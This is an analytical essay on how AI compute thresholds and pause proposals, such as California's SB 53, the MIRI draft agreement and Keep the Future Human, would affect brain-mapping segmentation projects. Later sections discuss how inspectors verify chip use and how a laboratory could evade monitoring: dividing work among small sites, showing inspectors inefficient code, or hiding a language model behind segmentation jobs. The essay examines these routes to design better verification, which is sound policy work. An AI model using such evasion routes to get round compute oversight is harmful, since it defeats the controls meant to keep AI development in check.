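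California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ FLOP of training, a hundred times more than the 10²⁴ FLOP used to train a 12-billion-weight model. If a laboratory instead fine-tuned a much larger model that had already passed the threshold, the adapted model would still be over it, because the law adds fine-tuning to the original training run. But the laboratory should not become a frontier developer by contributing 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP, because that definition depends on how much computing the laboratory itself has used or intends to use for training.

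An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning another covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is also far more than a proofreading project would need. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

A rule that binds a laboratory's supplier can still affect the laboratory, for example if the Commission restricted the supplier's model in Europe in the middle of a project.

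### How brain mapping compares with training frontier AI models

The 10²⁶-operation threshold was meant to pick out the most capable models, but developers can now train very capable ones with less compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That operation count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from an Anthropic employee.

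The largest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to that post that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, but not all. Nesov guesses that a bigger Anthropic model, whose training is due to start in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Work | FLOP | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Training all of a project's segmentation networks, upper estimate | 3 × 10²¹ | 1/30,000 |
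| Running three networks over the MICrONS mouse cortex | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 1/40,000 |
| Segmenting the H01 human cortex fragment with FFNs | 5 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ | 1/2,000 to 1/700 |
| Segmenting a mouse brain with affinities | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1/70 |
| Segmenting a mouse brain with the full FFN pipeline | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 times |
| Segmenting a human brain with affinities | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 36 times |
| Segmenting a human brain with the full FFN pipeline | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 3,600 times |

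Every connectome completed so far took far less computing than training a frontier model. A whole mouse brain would too, if the laboratory used affinities. Even with affinities, a human brain would take more computing than any of these training runs, including Nesov's guess for 2027.

Kaplan's figures also affect how long the present thresholds are likely to last. A model that advances the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under California's definition, although its developer may still be covered because of a larger model. This gives legislators a reason to lower the threshold. The legislature anticipated something similar in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), where it warned that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

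Even if lawmakers reduced 10²⁶ to 10²², a ten-thousandth of its present value, ordinary segmentation networks would stay well below it.

Some developers would rather pace AI by a measure other than compute. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in relying on this measure, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Such a limit could not apply to a segmentation network, which does not process text, but it could delay better general-purpose models that might be used for proofreading.

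### Changes proposed in 2026

In November 2026, California published recommendations for stricter rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes state standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. If "all AI companies" meant every organisation that trains a neural network, a firm that sold segmentation software could have legal duties however little compute it used. The announcement is mainly about powerful models, so a final law would probably be narrower.

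The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A segmentation network that makes labels for the next one slightly resembles this, but it supplies only training data. People choose the new network's design, train it and decide whether to use it. A cap would be more relevant if a laboratory had an AI agent design and train better segmentation networks by itself, though even then the agent would not be designing its own successor.

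Federal legislation could override the state thresholds. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators have worked on another draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A rule against unsafe models would depend more on what a model can do than on its training compute, which would favour a network that only traces neurons.

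### Should inference count?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, made the main case for training-compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that capable models can do more harm. A developer can also estimate the compute before training begins, and an outside party can check it against the hardware. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should be used first, to identify models for closer inspection, and that regulators need other evidence to decide what the developer should do.

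Counting only training also places the duties on a small number of developers. Once a model exists, thousands of organisations may run it, and most of them know little about how it works. Under a training threshold, these organisations don't have to count or report the computing operations they use.

Critics reply that training compute misses an increasingly important source of ability, the computing used when a model answers. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that this is partly why the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that if a smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer, a threshold on training may let the smaller one through. Both are mostly concerned with language models, and their arguments do not depend on how much data a laboratory processes with a narrow network.

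A rule that counted inference could affect brain mapping very differently depending on how it counted. Segmenting a mouse brain with the full FFN pipeline would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on total inference, and so would running any popular chatbot. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 500 trillion tokens. A billion people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in 50 days. Total inference measures how much people use a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

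Counting the operations behind a single answer or task would better address Ord's and Hooker's concern, since that is where extra inference makes a model more capable. One run of an FFN on its field of view takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A large language model that reasons over 10,000 tokens to make one proofreading decision takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much. A limit high enough to allow ordinary use of language models would not affect the FFN if the regulator treated each block of tissue as a separate task. If the regulator treated the whole brain as one task, the project would again have to count the operations for every voxel.

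## What the limits proposed for an AI pause would do

The main proposals for an AI pause would let laboratories train segmentation networks, but the strictest would limit how many chips they could run without inspectors. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets this limit at 16 H100s. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about ten years to segment a mouse brain with affinities and about a thousand years with the full FFN pipeline. A human brain would take at least 24,000 years. The draft allows larger clusters in monitored facilities, so a whole-brain project would depend mainly on whether inspectors accepted its work there.

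### Four proposals and their numbers

Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Their 2026 conference version and MIRI's May 2026 summary have the same limits. Later posts by MIRI's governance team, up to September 2026, are mostly about verification.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, proposed much looser limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its appendixes give the figures and explain how to count the computing.

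Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored two US bills. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Sanders unveiled the second bill on 23 September, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of that bill by Sanders and its House sponsor, Greg Casar, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development.

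| Proposal | Training | Chips or FLOP/s | Inference | Narrow or scientific uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models; monitored above 10²² | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | Allowed if inspectors can verify it | Encouraged; special permission can exceed the training ban |
| Keep the Future Human | Banned above 10²⁷ FLOP; registered above 10²⁵ | Remote permission needed for fast-connected clusters of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Banned above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Lighter safety and liability rules, but no exemption from registration or the caps |
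| U.S. Senate data centre bill | No FLOP limit | No new or upgraded AI data centres; one definition starts at 20 megawatts | Treated like training | No exemption |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Pause on advanced development, with no number in the summary | No number | Ban on deploying superintelligence | No explicit exemption in the summary |

The data centre bill has two definitions of an AI data centre. The first covers sites above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts can run roughly 14,000 of them. At 30% utilisation, they would segment a mouse brain in four days with affinities, or in 14 months with the full FFN pipeline. The second definition covers any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A regulator could apply this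 definition to a much smaller segmentation cluster, but a laboratory could still use existing data centres.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws. A British laboratory could therefore have trouble buying American chips to map a mouse brain, even though the construction ban applies only in the United States.

The superintelligence bill is less of an obstacle to connectome reconstruction. Its ban covers systems that match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A network that traces neurons fits neither description. The summary does not define the "advanced AI development" that the bill would pause, but such a narrow network seems unlikely to qualify.

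### Training under the caps

Training one segmentation network takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, at most a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring. The draft also counts large searches for good settings as training. Even if a regulator added up all of a project's training runs, the upper estimate of the total would be 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, still below the monitoring level.

A large pretrained model of microscope images could cross the monitoring threshold. Training TokenUnify's largest version took up to about 10²² FLOP, and training a model like the largest DINOv3 takes about 10²³. Before training one, a laboratory would have to submit its code and data for review and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. The laboratory could use only training techniques on an approved list, so a new way of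 pretraining on brain images might have to wait for approval.

The agreement's technical body could presume approval for a class of training runs, or even allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates, along with other activities that the body's director considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto such an exception.

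Fine-tuning an existing general-purpose model for proofreading would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, also far below the draft's limits. But training a new model with 12 billion weights takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about the level at which the draft bans training. Laboratories would therefore have to rely largely on general-purpose models that existed when the agreement began, and supplement them with specialised networks.

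Keep the Future Human sets a higher cap but counts more of the computing. A network's total includes the computing used to prepare its training data, including any used by other networks, back to the last significant change a person made. A network trained on an uncorrected FFN segmentation of a whole mouse brain would have a total of at least 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to require registration. A network trained on an uncorrected affinity segmentation of a whole human brain would exceed the 10²⁷ cap. Human proofreading of the segmentation would probably count as a significant change, which would exclude the earlier computing, but automated proofreading might not.

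### Reconstruction on sixteen H100s

The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Utilisation of 30% is reasonable for segmentation, since the chips often wait for images. In a year of 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, the largest unmonitored cluster performs:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Segmenting a mouse brain with affinities at 10 nm needs 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take ten years, or six at 50% utilisation.

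The table shows the same calculation for the two speeds in *Keep the Future Human*, again at 30% utilisation. A cluster needs about 1,000 H100s to reach a peak of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and about 100,000 to reach 10²⁰.

| Reconstruction | FLOP | 16 H100s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS mouse cortex, three networks | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 6 days | 2 hours | About a minute |
| Mouse brain, affinities | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years | 2 months | 14 hours |
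| Mouse brain, FFN with coarse-to-fine saving | 3 × 10²⁵ | 200 years | 3 years | 12 days |
| Mouse brain, full FFN pipeline | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | 16 years | 2 months |
| Human brain, affinities | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 24,000 years | 380 years | 4 years |
| Human brain, FFN with coarse-to-fine saving | 7 × 10²⁸ | 480,000 years | 7,600 years | 76 years |
| Human brain, full FFN pipeline | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 million years | 38,000 years | 380 years |

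Projects the size of those completed so far would fit under the MIRI cap. Reconstructing the human cortex fragment H01 under the cap would take four months to a year. The mouse hippocampus project, which covers 10 to 15 mm³, would take two to four months with affinities, but 20 to 30 years with the full FFN pipeline.

Faster chips would not shorten the work, because the cap is set in FLOP/s and a laboratory with chips twice as fast could run only half as many. Larger voxels or a more efficient method would shorten it. At 20 nm, computing affinities for a mouse brain would take about 15 months, and using images with protein barcodes could reduce this to about five weeks if they proved detailed enough. A human brain would still take too long. Even the 2017 CPU pipeline, which used at most 7 × 10⁴ FLOP per voxel and produced a rougher segmentation, could need up to 560 years at 10 nm.

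The MIRI cap also limits a cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. This matters to laboratories with older chips, because sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s reach the memory limit with only about a third of the H100s' speed. They would need more than 30 years to process a mouse brain with affinities.

These times leave out the other stages. Synapse detection and cell classification could double or triple the ten years. Proofreading with a large general-purpose model could add about 4,000 years, whereas a specialised network would add about three months.

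Agglomeration mostly needs CPUs, which the cap may also cover, since Scher and colleagues want it to apply to any hardware that could run AI. The 3,000 machines that grouped fragments for the mouse cortex reconstruction had a combined peak performance of about a quarter of the cap. Under the draft's alternative measure, which gives twice the weight to 32-bit operations, the machines would reach nearly half the cap. If each cubic millimetre kept all 3,000 busy for two weeks, a mouse brain would take them 19 years.

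The limit could also become stricter during a long project. Scher and colleagues suggest that a limit of 8 H100-equivalents might eventually be necessary, which would double the time needed to finish the remaining work. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen threefold each year. Their restrictions on AI research are meant to slow this trend, but if it continued, even small clusters would become a concern.

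### Dividing the work among small sites

Segmentation splits into independent jobs, so a laboratory could spread it over many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would segment a mouse brain in about five weeks using affinities, or in ten years using the full FFN pipeline. Using affinities, 2,400 such sites could segment a human brain in ten years.

Dividing a reconstruction among several sites could keep each site under a cap, but the MIRI draft includes rules against evasion. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Machines that take blocks of one brain from a shared online queue could fall under the last condition, even though they never exchange results. The draft also forbids owners from breaking up a large cluster to escape monitoring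 and from rotating chips between sites. Several universities that each segmented a different region from their own disks would have a stronger argument that their clusters are separate, because no network would connect their chips.

The bandwidth condition could also matter if the storage servers count as part of the cluster. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilisation can compute affinities for about 1.6 billion voxels per second, which requires reading about 13 gigabits per second. Sending three affinities per voxel back to storage would take another 38. To stay within the limit, the operator would have to group the voxels on site and send only the result. An FFN would read about 0.12 gigabits per second, which an ordinary office connection can supply.

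Keep the Future Human measures the rate of inference by dividing the computing used for each output by the time taken to produce it. For a network running steadily, this is roughly the speed of its cluster. If a regulator treated each segmented block as an output, a project could add clusters without approaching the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the regulator treated the whole connectome as a single output, it could add up the speeds of all the clusters. The requirement for remote permission at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be easier to avoid, because it applies only to clusters with fast connections, which segmentation does not need.

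Splitting the work between buildings would not get around a limit on the total number of chips, because segmenting a human brain in ten years with affinities takes about 38,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, however many buildings they occupy. The MIRI draft sets no such limit, but it would allow the agreement's council to restrict annual production of AI chips. If it did, a brain project would compete for chips with other users of AI, such as hospitals and companies.

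### What an inspector can see

Inspectors under the MIRI draft would first have to tell training from inference. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested capping the bandwidth between chips so that they can run models but not train large ones. The cap withstood basic attempts to evade it, including DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips exchange updates less often. The paper also checked whether image and video generation would exceed the cap, and found that they needed less communication than training.

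Segmentation should pass this test easily, because its jobs are independent. But passing shows only that the chips are not doing large-scale training. They could be tracing neurons or running a language model that designs better AI. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and can keep a chip's power use high for months. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to rule out dangerous inference than to detect the training of a new model.

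Detailed measurements might distinguish segmentation from language-model jobs if the operator isn't disguising the work. A U-Net applies a small set of weights to a large image, while a language model repeatedly reads billions of weights from memory. Segmentation also takes in a steady stream of images. But someone hiding a language model could run a U-Net on the same chips, or load images that no program used.

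Repeating some of the work is a better test, and the MIRI draft includes it among its methods. A segmentation network should give almost exactly the same result each time it runs with the same images, weights, code and starting points. An inspector could choose 500 blocks at random and segment them again. If the laboratory had faked 1% of its blocks, the inspector would have over a 99% chance of catching at least one.

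Checking the output would confirm the result but not how much computing it took. The 2017 CPU pipeline needed 284 times fewer operations than a simple program that gave the same output. A dishonest laboratory could show inspectors the slow program, run the fast one, and use more than 99% of its computing for something else. Inspectors would therefore need to check the efficiency of the code as well as its output.

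### Ways to permit reconstruction

One option, already in the MIRI draft, is to do the work in a monitored facility. The draft sets no fixed limit on the number of chips there, and the owner can keep them, although a small cluster might have to move to a larger data centre. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, because many people already use distant computers through the cloud. It would be harder for a brain project, because half an exabyte of mouse images would take almost 13 years to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. The laboratory would have to ship disks, pay for a much faster connection or put its microscopes near the facility. Inspectors could also interrupt the work by turning off any chips whose use they could not verify. The risk of misuse would be lower than with unmonitored chips, but someone could still hide a language model there.

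A regulator could also approve specific code and configure the chips to run nothing else. The approval would have to cover the weights, because code that accepts any weights can run a different network. A simpler rule might limit the number of weights. An FFN has about half a million and nnU-Net about 28 million, so a limit of 100 million would allow both but exclude today's capable language models. It would also rule out using large general-purpose models for proofreading.

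The main drawback of approved code would be delay. Laboratories often retrain their networks and fix their software, and each new version would need another review. Chips would also need secure mechanisms that their owners could not disable. Scher and colleagues think these might take two to five years to develop, plus time to build new chips or modify old ones. Until then, inspectors would have to do more of the checking in person.

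A scientific licence would let a named laboratory run more than 16 H100s on its own premises. This would suit projects that process images as their microscopes produce them. The laboratory would have to apply for the licence, admit inspectors and plan without knowing whether the licence would be renewed. The risk of misuse is greater than in a monitored facility, because the laboratory would control the chips between inspections. Requiring slow connections between the chips would make large-scale training much harder with little effect on segmentation, but it would not prevent the laboratory from running an existing language model.

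The regulator could instead grant a fixed allowance of FLOP for each brain. Keep the Future Human describes hardware that would make this possible, because it reports its use to a remote "governor" and needs permission to continue. An allowance of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a mouse brain would also encourage laboratories to use affinities, since the full FFN pipeline needs a hundred times as much. But this allowance is larger than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training, so a laboratory could use it for a banned training run. Releasing it in small instalments would not prevent this, because a laboratory can stop a training run and resume it later. The regulator would have to restrict the allowance to approved code.

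### Whether an exemption would weaken the cap

One objection to licensing chips for brain mapping is that they can also be used for other work, such as training AI. The table shows how many H100s a project would need at 30% utilisation, and how soon the same chips could reach the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training. The last column uses the draft's assumptions for training, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and also assumes fast connections between the chips.

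| Project | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain in five years, affinities | 32 | 1 year |
| Mouse brain in five years, FFN with coarse-to-fine saving | 640 | 18 days |
| Mouse brain in five years, full FFN pipeline | 3,200 | 4 days |
| Human brain in ten years, affinities | 38,000 | 7 hours |

Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training computation. Inspectors would have about one year to catch a violation if the licence allowed 32, and only a few days if it allowed 3,200. The laboratory could also do harm without training anything. At 30% utilisation, 3,200 H100s could produce almost 5 million tokens per second with a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, enough to run tens of thousands of AI agents at once. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough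 for such work to bring superintelligence much closer, but models have improved considerably since then, and the same paper said that more capable models would require controls on inference too.

An exemption could also set a precedent. Climate scientists and drug researchers could reasonably ask for the same treatment, and each new group of licensed chips would give inspectors more to watch. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, but say that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *Is a pause enforceable*, a 2026 forum post, introduces a paper on whether every such policy has a size below which enforcement breaks down. Allowing thousands of small brain-mapping sites would bring a pause closer to that point. Governments might also suspect each other's brain projects of being a cover for AI development, especially projects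 with tens of thousands of chips.

These are good reasons not to exempt brain mapping from monitoring, but weaker reasons to forbid it in monitored facilities. The smallest project in the table would gain only about five years from doubling the cap, and it could do without an exemption by using larger voxels or sending its images to a monitored data centre. A human brain project would need far more chips than any strict regime would leave unmonitored. The most defensible arrangement would combine a monitored facility, approved code and slow connections between the chips. It would still depend on inspectors being able to detect a language model running alongside the segmentation.

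Monitoring the chips does not address the concern that the research itself could lead to more capable AI. The MIRI draft permits research on scientific applications that does not advance general cognitive abilities, and mapping a brain seems to qualify. But its notes list connectomics among the "other AI paradigms" that the agreement might later restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A laboratory that began a ten-year reconstruction under the agreement could therefore lose permission to finish it, even if it complied with every limit on its chips. Such a restriction could conflict with MIRI's 2024 strategy update, which suggests that researchers could pursue brain emulation during a halt.
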